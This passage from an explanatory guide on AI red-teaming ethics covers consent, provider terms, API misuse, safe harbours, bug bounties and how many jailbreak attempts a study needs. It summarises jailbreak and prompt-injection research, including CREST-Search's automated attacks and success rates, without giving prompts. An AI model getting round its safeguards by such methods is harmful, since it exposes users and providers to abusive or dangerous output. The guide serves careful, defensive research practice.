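3. Describe what the team did to reduce the harms, and which ones remain.
4. Explain why the team decided to run the study and, separately, why it decided to publish.

Counting rights violations separately from tangible harm matters most for deception. A moderator who spends five minutes on a fake review suffers almost no tangible harm, but the researcher still took away her choice about taking part. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) concentrates on the first step, identifying stakeholders, and works through examples from one lab's papers. In the Minnesota case, that step alone would have identified the maintainers, the companies that ship Linux and the people who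 run it.

Under the 2026 USENIX guidelines, researchers who test live services without consent should consider the provider's computing costs and staff time, as well as the service's other users. They should scale the experiment down where they can, and they cannot justify it merely by citing earlier studies that did the same. IEEE S&P's 2027 call for papers has a similar passage, which its 2026 call lacked. It lists wasting employees' time and "upsetting or confusing" a system's owners, operators or users as harms that researchers should discuss. Under this rule, Wu and Lu would have had to address such harms in their paper, whatever their university's board had decided.

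Under one USENIX rule, it is unethical for researchers to foresee that an activity might have negative outcomes, do it anyway, and then document how to avoid those outcomes in future. Read literally, this would ban nearly every live test, since nearly all of them might have some negative outcome. The sensible reading is that researchers cannot skip a precaution and then publish advice to take it.

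In July 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) dropped the mandatory appendix for the following year. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for studies with new or substantial risks. This should spare reviewers some boilerplate, but it relies on researchers to recognise which kind of study they have, and Lu thought his was regular bug patching.

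None of these conferences treats university approval as proof that a study is ethical. USENIX's guidelines warn that boards may not know computer security well, and NDSS warns that an exemption from review may not be enough. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, calls approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". Researchers whose institutions have no board can therefore make their case directly.

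Conference ethics review comes too late. NAACL, a language-technology conference, tried it in 2021, and its chairs then wrote in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that a programme committee is not the best group to do it, because researchers have finished the study and written it up by the time the committee sees it. The chairs wanted ethics review to take place while researchers are designing a study. Rejecting a paper may deter the next team, but by then a maintainer may already have spent an evening on a fake patch.

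### Thirteen mentions and one ethics board

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to attack computer systems. The papers mentioned ethical considerations for 13 of the prototypes, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

The second figure is less damning than it looks. All the prototypes ran in some kind of virtual or sandboxed test environment, and a researcher who attacks her own virtual machine has nobody to ask for consent. The first figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because a single paragraph on possible misuse was enough to count as a mention. Most of the papers discussed what criminals might do with the tool, which is a different question from whom the experiment itself could harm. Happe and Cito point out that the sandboxes typically protected the researchers'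 own infrastructure and not necessarily anyone else's. (They also co-wrote three of the 16 papers, all of which count as mentioning ethics.)

Some ethics statements do not match their papers' results. One paper reported that its system let language models fully complete multi-stage attacks in 5 of 10 test environments and partly succeed in 9. Its ethics section played down the danger on the grounds that the system had only a few attack capabilities.

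Another team tried its prototype on about 50 real websites, found a security flaw in one, and could not contact the site's creator. Happe and Cito ask how the team got approval for the test. If it could not reach the creator to report the flaw, it presumably had not reached them for permission either. A bug bounty programme, which is a standing invitation to test, might have covered the site. An ethics section can look responsible without answering this question. To tell whether a team dealt with consent, a reader can look for the name of the person who gave it, or the reason nobody could.

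### When researchers can do without consent

A good starting point is Mayrhofer's rule, from the LWN discussion, that research on people needs their explicit, informed consent. Exceptions are limited to rare cases where asking would undermine a goal of overriding public interest. Researchers cannot grant themselves an exception, and an independent committee must closely oversee the study.

Researchers often need a much smaller exception to informed consent than they think. The researcher in Leeds can ask the forum's owner for permission to test the moderators. The owner tells the moderators that some fake reviews will arrive before Christmas and lets anyone opt out. The researcher then sends ten reviews of Quillfeather's. If a moderator approves one, the owner holds it back so that no reader sees it. Afterwards, the researcher tells the moderators which reviews were hers and deletes the results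 of anyone who objects. The moderators have consented to everything except the timing and content of the reviews, and an ethics board could reasonably waive consent for those.

If the owner refuses, the researcher cannot treat the refusal as proof that consent was impracticable. She asked, and the answer was no.

Strangers who might read a false AI answer are a harder case because the researcher will never know who they are, so she can't ask for their consent beforehand or debrief them afterwards. Their only protection is that the claim is harmless. A waiver is therefore defensible for an invented soup that hardly anyone will look for, but not for an invented eye disease. The researcher can still find the address of the page's host and write to it.

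Where the risk is small but the deception could feel insulting, a researcher can describe the plan to twenty people similar to those it would affect and ask whether they would mind. Their answers give the ethics board better evidence than the researcher's own guess, though they are not consent, since nobody can consent for somebody else in this way. The Zurich team could have described its invented assault survivor to twenty members of another debating forum and would probably have learned within an afternoon whether they minded.

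## Provider terms, API access and protection for good-faith testing

AI providers state in advance what testing they allow, whereas a forum's owner can respond to a proposed test only if a researcher asks. Provider terms are the contract and usage policies attached to an account or API key, and a researcher accepts them when she signs up. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid much of what attack researchers do unless the company has approved it first.

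### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but OpenAI defines neither phrase. A researcher who checks, without being asked by OpenAI, whether ChatGPT will repeat a fake restaurant review is arguably doing unsolicited safety testing. The policies also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training rival models, so it is unclear whether the permission extends to attacks. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case.

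Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific, banning jailbreaking and prompt injection by name unless Anthropic has authorised them. It can also apply to tests of another company's product, because it covers whatever people write with Claude. It bans using Claude to create fake reviews, or to fill the sources of AI answers with content "that misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". If the researcher in Leeds asked Claude to draft her review of Quillfeather's, she would break these rules even if she tested only ChatGPT. A page on her own domain with her name and a notice that the restaurant is invented would probably comply, because it would be open about its origin.

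Google's rules are harder to find. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of five providers. For Gemini, they found one set of terms for its API, another for Google's APIs in general, and a prohibited-use policy for all of Google's generative AI, with only a few specific clauses in each category. The December 2024 version of that policy barred users from bypassing safety filters but allowed for exceptions on scientific grounds. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the five providers' terms would prohibit research on poisoning models or breaching their guardrails "despite its importance".

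Most of OpenAI's practical rules are in two contracts. The *Terms of Use* (2026) cover people who use ChatGPT, with a separate version for Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The services agreement, published in May 2025, covers businesses and API customers.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | Bans it, with exceptions for approved partners | Bans it without prior authorisation |
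| Automated querying | Bans automated collection of answers from ChatGPT; API customers may extract data only in the ways the service permits | Bans automated account creation and spam |
| Rate limits | Bans circumventing them | Bans bypassing restrictions in general |
| Several accounts | Bans sharing a login, and set-ups that avoid usage limits | Bans them if the aim is to avoid detection or get round guardrails or a ban |
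| Passing on access | Bans selling or transferring API keys | Bans unauthorised resale |

The ban on automated collection is awkward for researchers who need to test the public product instead of the API. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on consumer health chatbots, describes the same difficulty and proposes a recognised way to get permission, which does not yet exist.

Small studies can avoid the problem by having a person type the questions. At two minutes each, one round of Liu and colleagues' 1,200 queries would take 40 hours, which is tedious but possible. Repeating it every day for two weeks would take 560 hours.

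Researchers can also reach models through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account, but the providers' rules still apply. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who come through authorised resellers, and OpenAI now requires approval for any intermediary that gives third parties direct access to its models. Testing can also affect the reseller, which may have to explain a burst of jailbreak prompts if a provider traces them to it.

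### What counts as API misuse

API misuse means using access to a model for a purpose other than the one the provider granted it for, or taking more access than the provider granted. The reason it is wrong differs from case to case, and the provider is not always the one harmed.

Suppose a provider allows each account 100 requests a minute, and a researcher evades the limit by spreading 100,000 prompts over ten accounts. She finishes in under two hours instead of about 17, but she has saved that time by taking capacity the provider meant for ten customers.

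**Opening a new account after a ban.** Even if the provider was wrong to suspend a researcher, it has no quick way to tell her from a criminal who also opens a new account, and she makes that harder by hiding who she is. OpenAI accepts appeals, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include one on warnings and appeals.

OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make credits non-transferable and limit them to the service for which OpenAI issued them. The terms do not restrict the research topic, but a grant application usually does. A team that receives credits to study medical answers and spends them on its own coding has misled the funder and may have displaced another applicant.

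OpenAI holds account owners responsible for what happens under their accounts. If a researcher sends jailbreak prompts with a colleague's API key and OpenAI suspends the account, the colleague loses access for her own work. Her consent does not solve this, because her contract with OpenAI does not allow her to share the key.

A researcher can stay within the rate limit and still cost the provider a lot of money, for instance by sending prompts designed to make a model run for as long as possible. Pay-per-use API customers cover most of that expense, but users on free or flat-rate plans do not, and neither group pays for the staff who investigate a suspected attack.

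**Sending personal data.** A researcher might paste strangers' real conversations into a chatbot to see whether it leaks them. OpenAI may use what people type into ChatGPT to improve its models unless they opt out, but it promises not to use API customers' data this way unless they agree. OpenAI also bans inferring sensitive attributes about individuals, so profiling Reddit members, as the Zurich experiment did, would break its current rules if done with OpenAI's models. Tests using invented people would usually work as well.

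### Is breaking the terms wrong in itself?

A researcher who clicks "I agree" has made a promise, and people should generally keep their promises. An obvious objection is that this promise is unusual, because users don't negotiate the terms of a chatbot account with a company like OpenAI. Davidson and colleagues also point out that users tend not to read terms, that the language is hard to follow and that companies change it at irregular intervals.

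That reply works better for ordinary users than for researchers. A researcher who has read the ban on jailbreaks and accepts the terms while planning to break it makes a promise she does not mean to keep. She also cannot treat leniency as permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but under OpenAI's terms, failing to enforce a rule does not waive it. Her promise therefore gives her a reason to comply, though a fairly weak one. It could hardly oblige her to ignore a flaw that might injure people outside the contract.

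Perhaps the terms matter mainly because they show what would hurt people. Rate limits keep the service running for other customers, and privacy rules protect people whose data someone might paste in. On this view, a breach is wrong when it causes the kind of harm the rule exists to prevent, and a harmless breach, like crossing an empty road on a red light, is at most a minor wrong.

An outsider may not know whether breaking a provider's rule could harm anyone else. Before *Fetch, Read, Reuse* was published, a researcher could reasonably have believed that a page she asked a chatbot to read affected only her. A researcher who can't explain what a rule protects, and why her test doesn't endanger what it protects, should follow the rule.

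The terms are also an imperfect guide to what is harmful. OpenAI states in its *Service terms* (2026) that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Yet Davidson and colleagues note that in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week were asking health questions. The clause in the terms may do more to limit OpenAI's liability than to keep patients safe. A study can also comply with every provider's terms and still do harm, since spreading claims about bixonimania, for example, required no jailbreaking.

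Some researchers think the terms mainly protect companies from scrutiny. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Longpre and colleagues describe the case of an artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and later changed its terms to penalise such research. Under the licence for Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, users would lose the right to use the model if they sued over intellectual property and used its outputs as evidence.

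Breaking a rule can be a public service if the rule exists to hide a product's faults. But a rule made for a bad motive can still be useful, because a clause that keeps out critics also keeps out blackmailers. Any researcher who loses an account can also convince herself that the company was afraid of what she might find. It helps to ask what the rule restricts. A penalty for investigating copyright protects almost nobody except the company, while a rate limit protects its customers. People disagree about the ban on jailbreaks because it protects both the company and the public.

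### When a breach is justified

Each of these views captures part of the problem, and a researcher can combine them into five conditions:

1. The finding would matter to people outside the company, and no permitted method would produce it.
2. She has asked the provider for permission and given it reasonable time to reply, say 30 days.
3. In her case, the rule protects only the provider. Nobody else loses capacity, privacy or an account.
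4. She uses her own account and her real name, and sends no more than she needs.
5. She reports the breach in her paper and does not try to evade a suspension.

A researcher who sends a few dozen jailbreak prompts from her own account can meet all five conditions, provided that she could not learn the same thing from a model on her own computer. Automated collection of 1,200 answers from a public website probably fails the first condition, because someone could type the questions in a week. The 560-hour version is more likely to meet it. Using a colleague's key fails the third and fourth conditions, and opening a new account after a ban fails the fifth.

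The second condition, asking the provider first, could undermine some tests, because a provider that knows about a study could quietly fix the flaw or treat the researcher's account differently. The researcher can reduce this risk by asking in general terms, as companies do before fake phishing tests, and leaving out the prompts and dates. If the provider still fixes the flaw early, the public benefits even if she can no longer publish the paper.

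A researcher may go ahead after an AI provider refuses permission, even though a forum owner's refusal should stop her. The forum's moderators would be subjects of the experiment and would bear the burden. An AI company that refuses is deciding whether outsiders may examine a product that millions of people rely on, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. Its refusal therefore deserves less weight, though it still counts if the company gives a reason that concerns other people's safety.

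Under Lent and colleagues' white-hat norms, she would need consent even then. That requirement makes the most sense for break-ins, which can expose customers' data or take a system down. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same text box that everyone uses, and that difference is large enough to permit a narrow exception.

### The New York Times and the "hacking" accusation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its evidence included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI responded in a February 2024 motion that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to the motion, getting these results took tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, answered that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look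 for evidence of copying.

Longpre and colleagues cite the dispute as proof that researchers face real legal risks. They slightly overstate OpenAI's position when they describe it as trying to get the case dismissed on the ground that the Times's research was hacking. The accusation appeared in the motion's introduction, but the legal arguments for dismissal concerned other issues, such as how long ago some of the copying took place. Even so, a small research group that saw the word "hack" in a court filing might well have dropped a similar project.

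The Times typed prompts into a product that was open to it and got back text from its own articles. "Hacking" is a poor description of what OpenAI alleged, because the Times did not get past anybody's password or read another customer's data. It may well have broken OpenAI's terms, so the better question is whether breaking them was justified.

The first condition favours the Times. Every author whose work is on the web has an interest in whether a model has memorised it, and OpenAI was very unlikely to approve a search for evidence against itself. The third condition also seems satisfied, since other customers lost only a little computing capacity. As for the fifth, the newspaper put its examples in a public court file.

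The second and fourth conditions are harder. If someone planning to sue asks the company for permission to test, the company can change the product before anyone records what it does. Courts can order supervised testing once a case has begun, but a plaintiff needs some evidence to begin one. The exception should cover preserving evidence that might disappear, but not months of further probing once that evidence is safe.

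The number of attempts mostly affects what the examples prove. If the 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.5%, they would still show that the model had stored the articles, because it could not have produced long passages word for word by luck, but not that ordinary users often get free articles from ChatGPT. If the Times left the number out, OpenAI had a fair complaint that the evidence was incomplete.

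The Times also wanted money, which academic researchers usually do not. This is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but it does not make the prompts more harmful. People with something at stake are often the only ones willing to pay for an investigation.

### Contract law and computer-misuse law

A breach of terms is generally a matter for contract law. As *Testing the Black Box* notes, the platform can close an account, block a network address, send a cease-and-desist letter or sue. OpenAI's services agreement, which covers its API, generally rules out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who has circumvented safeguards or rate limits loses that protection.

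Unauthorised access is more serious because it can be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access when she enters files or areas that are off limits to her, not merely when she uses permitted access for an improper purpose. A jailbreak is hard to classify under this narrow reading because the researcher is allowed to use the chat box but gets output that the provider tried to block.

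Longpre and colleagues also point to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers asked for an exemption because the law hindered their work, and researchers who study bias in AI systems later petitioned for their own.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It covers people who test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy restrains federal prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing. It may also leave out much AI research. An agent that leaks a user's email because of hidden text plainly has a security flaw, but a chatbot that repeats false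 medical advice might not. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

In Leeds, the relevant law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access a crime. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Until such a defence is in force, a British researcher who might be accused of unauthorised access should get the system owner's written permission.

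### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or suspend researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed that AI companies make two such promises.

Under the **legal safe harbour**, a company would not sue a researcher who followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and when they may publish. It would treat her work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any conflicting terms for that work only. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

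Under the **technical safe harbour**, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise a researcher's account. It would arrange independent review of research proposals, offer an appeal against suspensions and restore wrongly penalised accounts. A researcher needs this as well as legal protection because a company can end her study by closing her account, without taking legal action.

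In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

#### The seven developers

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several companies protected people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. These protections generally did not cover jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so each could withdraw its protection from someone whose findings it disliked.

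Two companies went further. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour after seeing a draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary of the proposal on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site.

Enforcement was opaque. Only Google and Inflection gave users reasons for acting against them, and the reviewers found evidence of an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check how many there were or whether they were justified. The account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among the authors and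 their colleagues. As they acknowledge, it leaves out people who gave up before starting, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, because people who have lost accounts are more likely to join a campaign on the issue.

#### Would bad actors claim it?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection for good-faith testing would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. A fraudster caught jailbreaking a chatbot could not qualify just by saying that he was doing research. He would have to show that he reported the flaw, kept it confidential and harmed nobody, which he will rarely be able to do. He also remains liable for anything that was already illegal.

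This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a lawsuit comes after the testing. It is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because a provider has to decide within hours whether to suspend an account. Suppose that 10,000 accounts a month trigger a provider's jailbreak alarm and 50 of them belong to researchers. If the provider exempts everyone who claims to be a researcher, attackers can make the same claim and the alarm is useless. If it suspends everyone and hears appeals, 50 studies stop until their appeals are decided.

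Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them, so the provider could tell those 50 accounts from the rest. Researchers without an institution, such as the artist whom Midjourney suspended, would still depend on appeals.

Neither arrangement deals with output that is dangerous in itself. A person who extracts working instructions for a weapon and then reports the flaw has followed the rules but still has the instructions. Providers can reasonably exclude such topics from a general safe harbour and have vetted people test them instead.

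### What companies have adopted

#### Bug bounties

OpenAI opened a bounty for safety flaws in March 2026. It covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's agent, making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least half the time, which is a high bar. Spira and colleagues' squatting attack did not work that often, yet a company would want to know about a similar weakness in an agent with millions of users.

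The programme also accepts reports of ways to bypass OpenAI's controls on automation or evade its bans, so the company will consider paying for reports of methods that its terms forbid. This is acceptable because OpenAI has given permission and the researcher discloses the method instead of using it.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, but researchers can apply to join private campaigns that OpenAI runs on particular harms, such as biological risks. OpenAI's separate policy on technical vulnerabilities also excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other reporting channels. Given the present ban on unsolicited safety testing, the 2024 promise about academic safety research may no longer stand, so anyone relying on it has reason to check.

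Anthropic's help pages list a bug bounty for model safety and a page on exceptions to its usage policy. Its rules protect security research on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test, and on systems covered by an authorised bounty or disclosure programme. Under the disclosure policy that CyberScoop quotes, researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw exists, and they must coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed about the limits of such a programme.

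#### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing. It also promises to give researchers limited exemptions from its terms and to support them if a third party pursues them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

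The guidance also addresses the complaint about sole discretion. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common research practice. This improves on the 2024 policies, but the guidance names no independent judge to settle disputes.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes. Opting in does not widen the list of systems that outsiders may test, so a company can display the badge and keep its main chatbot out of scope. HackerOne names Anthropic among its customers in the announcement, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour.

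#### Selected researchers and embedded evaluators

OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, whom it selects through applications. They have permission to test, but OpenAI chooses the questions they investigate. It picks testers for each task, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

Embedded evaluators get much deeper access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties to such agreements consider an explicit legal safe harbour that lists protected activities and when protection ends. A safe harbour gives evaluators a reason to stay within agreed methods, but negotiating it makes the arrangement slower and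 more expensive. An organisation with lawyers can manage the extra time and expense more easily than a doctoral student with a three-month project.

A company could help the student without negotiating with her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can post testing permissions on their websites and promise not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to provider terms, modelled on academic licences for software and data, which would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. A standard addendum would save universities from interpreting each provider's rules separately. It could also cover research that has little to do with security, such as whether a chatbot can infer people's emotions.

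### What remains unprotected

The main gap in protection is for research on model behaviour that the provider hasn't invited. An independent researcher who tries to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude has to get the company's permission, be admitted to a private programme or be willing to break the terms. The same applies to automated collection from ChatGPT's public website, even if every question is harmless.

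A company's protection for researchers also extends only to its own systems. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and OpenAI's bounty requires some tests involving outside tools to comply with third parties' terms. An AI company cannot authorise a fake review on someone else's forum or promise that the forum's owner will not sue. Its promise also cannot protect researchers from prosecution if the content they generate is illegal in itself.

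Almost none of these protections would cover the Quillfeather's study. The fake review does not hijack anyone's agent, so the researcher could not rely on OpenAI's bounty, and she does not work for an embedded evaluator. She can still write to OpenAI before she starts and ask for an exception, giving the number of questions and the length of the study. If OpenAI agrees in writing, she may question ChatGPT, but she still needs the forum owner's permission to post the review.

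## How many jailbreak attempts a study may make

A researcher who asks a provider for permission to test its chatbot should say how many jailbreak prompts she will send. More attempts make her result more precise, but each successful one produces output the provider is trying to prevent. She can work out the number beforehand from the question she wants to answer, and it is often smaller than she expects.

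### What another attempt costs

A successful attempt creates harmful text that somebody has to store, read or destroy. A failed one still uses the provider's computers and may trigger an alert that its staff investigate. Keeping to the provider's rate limit spreads this load over more hours without reducing it. If people grade the answers, they may spend days reading threats or descriptions of self-harm.

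Low API fees give researchers little financial reason to limit their attempts. In *CREST-Search*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) attacked four commercial language models that search the web, two from OpenAI and two from Google. They counted a query as a success if the answer, or a page it cited, contained harmful content. For harassment, allowing up to ten rounds of automatic revision cost $2.22 in API fees per 100 queries.

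More attempts can also improve the attack. Chen and colleagues trained a model on queries that had worked so that it could write new ones. Its queries succeeded 80.5% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a general model without that training. Deleting the harmful answers does not remove this risk, because the prompts are enough to train on. A researcher who keeps thousands of successful prompts should guard them as carefully as the answers.

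### What another attempt buys

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the researcher needs to bring this down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. That is 59 attempts if the true rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

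If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. This approximation works well for about 30 or more attempts. After 300 refusals in a row, a researcher can say that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

Measuring a rate, as opposed to finding one success, takes a different formula. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, she needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

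If half of all jailbreak attempts succeed, estimating the success rate with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 97 attempts, and a margin of 5 points takes 385. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of harmful outputs, from about 49 to about 193. Halving it again, to 2.5 points, takes 1,537 attempts and produces about 769 harmful outputs.

The number of attempts can be a poor guide to the harm. A search for a rare flaw produces about three harmful outputs however rare the flaw is, since 59 prompts at a 5% rate and 299 prompts at a 1% rate both produce roughly 3. Almost all the other outputs are refusals, so the main problem is the load on the service. A study that sends 299 prompts to look for a 1% flaw can therefore produce far fewer harmful outputs than one that sends 97 to measure a 50% flaw.

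High precision rarely justifies the extra attempts it requires, since a provider has the same reason to fix its safeguards whether they fail 45% or 55% of the time. Precision matters more when a researcher wants to compare two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has cut the success rate from 50% to 40%, she needs about 385 attempts before the fix and 385 after. If she only wants to detect a large drop, such as from 50% to 10%, about 20 before and 20 after are enough.

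A researcher can also use more attempts to cover more topics, languages or kinds of request. She usually learns more from ten prompts on each of ten topics than from a hundred on one. But with ten attempts per topic, the margin of error for each topic is about 31 percentage points, so she should report the overall rate and not rank the topics.

### One try per prompt or many

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again, and slightly reworded versions of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The provider may also notice the attack partway through and treat the account more strictly.

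Statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect. If a researcher makes N attempts with k tries per prompt, they are worth only

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Here ρ measures how strongly tries on the same prompt agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With ρ = 0.5, trying 100 prompts ten times each is worth about 182 independent attempts, not 1,000. Even with unlimited tries, those 100 prompts could never be worth more than 200.

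The results in *CREST-Search* suggest that this is a real problem. For harassment, 34.6% of cases succeeded with a limit of one round, and 73.8% with a limit of ten. If each round had an independent 34.6% chance of success, 98.6% of cases would have succeeded within ten rounds (1 − 0.654¹⁰). The actual rate was lower even though the software revised the queries between rounds, which should have made later ones more effective, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

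Repeating prompts also lets a study measure how much persistence helps an attacker, whereas one try per prompt shows only how often an attack works for someone who uses it once. Suppose one try on each of 100 prompts gives ten successes. Every prompt might work 10% of the time, or ten prompts might always work and the other ninety never. An attacker who tried each prompt up to ten times would eventually succeed with about 65% of them in the first case, but still only 10% in the second.

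The researcher can tell these two cases apart by retrying 29 of the prompts that failed, instead of making 1,000 attempts. If every prompt works 10% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one retry will succeed, whereas if the failed prompts never work, none will. Either way, she should expect no more than about three extra harmful outputs.

A researcher who needs many tries per prompt can move on to the next prompt after the first success, as Chen and colleagues did when revising their queries. She still learns how long a persistent attacker would need, and no prompt produces more than one harmful output.

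### A budget for one study

Suppose the researcher in Leeds wants to know how often jailbreak prompts can make three chat services write abusive messages to a named person. She addresses all the messages to the invented chef of Quillfeather's, so that no real person is the target. A pilot with a few prompts suggests a success rate of about 40%. She considers four plans:

| Plan | Attempts | Expected abusive messages | Margin for each service |
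|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 3 services, 10 tries each | 3,000 | 1,200 | 7 points (if ρ = 0.5) |
| 100 prompts, 3 services, 1 try each | 300 | 120 | 10 points |
| 40 prompts, 3 services, 1 try each | 120 | 48 | 15 points |
| 100 harmless stand-in prompts and 20 real ones, 3 services, 1 try each | 360 | 24 | 10 points for the stand-in, 21 for the real prompts |

The first plan is hard to justify. Compared with the second, it adds 2,700 attempts and 1,080 abusive messages to narrow the margin of error by about 2.5 points. If two people grade every answer, each also has to read 1,200 abusive messages instead of 120.

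The second plan seems reasonable for rude letters to a fictional chef. If the study were about encouraging self-harm, where each answer is more distressing to read and more dangerous if it leaks, the fourth plan would be better. But with only 20 real prompts, the fourth plan can detect only a large difference between the stand-in and the real task. If the stand-in succeeds 45% of the time and the real prompts 35%, she cannot tell whether the gap is due to chance.

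A researcher should write down the number of attempts before starting and add a small reserve for technical failures, perhaps 30 attempts on top of 300. Otherwise it is tempting to keep going until the result looks impressive.

### How many attempts published studies made

Chen and colleagues ran 1,500 test cases three times each, with 100 cases for every combination of five kinds of harmful content and three styles of query. If every case went to all four models, they sent 18,000 queries. At their success rate of 80.5%, about 14,500 would have counted as successes. In roughly three-quarters of those, the answer was harmless but cited a harmful page, so the models would have written about 3,700 harmful answers.

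Two studies of other kinds of attack on deployed services were much smaller. In Spira and colleagues' squatting study, the whole attack worked in five of 20 trials. The true success rate could plausibly be between 11% and 47%, but they mainly wanted to know whether the attack could work at all, and 20 trials were enough to show that it could. Liu and colleagues sent 1,200 queries a round, but these were ordinary questions, so the number mattered mainly for the load on the services.

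The *CREST-Search* total looks too high for its main finding. The best of the four older test sets in the comparison succeeded 11.6% of the time, and a gap between 11.6% and 80.5% would almost certainly have shown up with 20 queries from each. Chen and colleagues also wanted separate results for each kind of content and each model, which takes more queries. But 20 cases per combination instead of 100, with one try each, would have meant 1,200 queries and about 970 successes, and would still have measured each model's overall rate to within about five points.

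The limit of ten rounds per case is a useful precaution, but it does not cap the total number of attempts in the study. A researcher could double the number of cases, and with it the possible harm, while still following the limit.

Papers should report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a higher count of harmful outputs may reflect more testing rather than a more dangerous system. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) If the number of attempts is missing, a careful company that tests a lot can look worse than one that hardly tests.

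### Substitutes for harmful output

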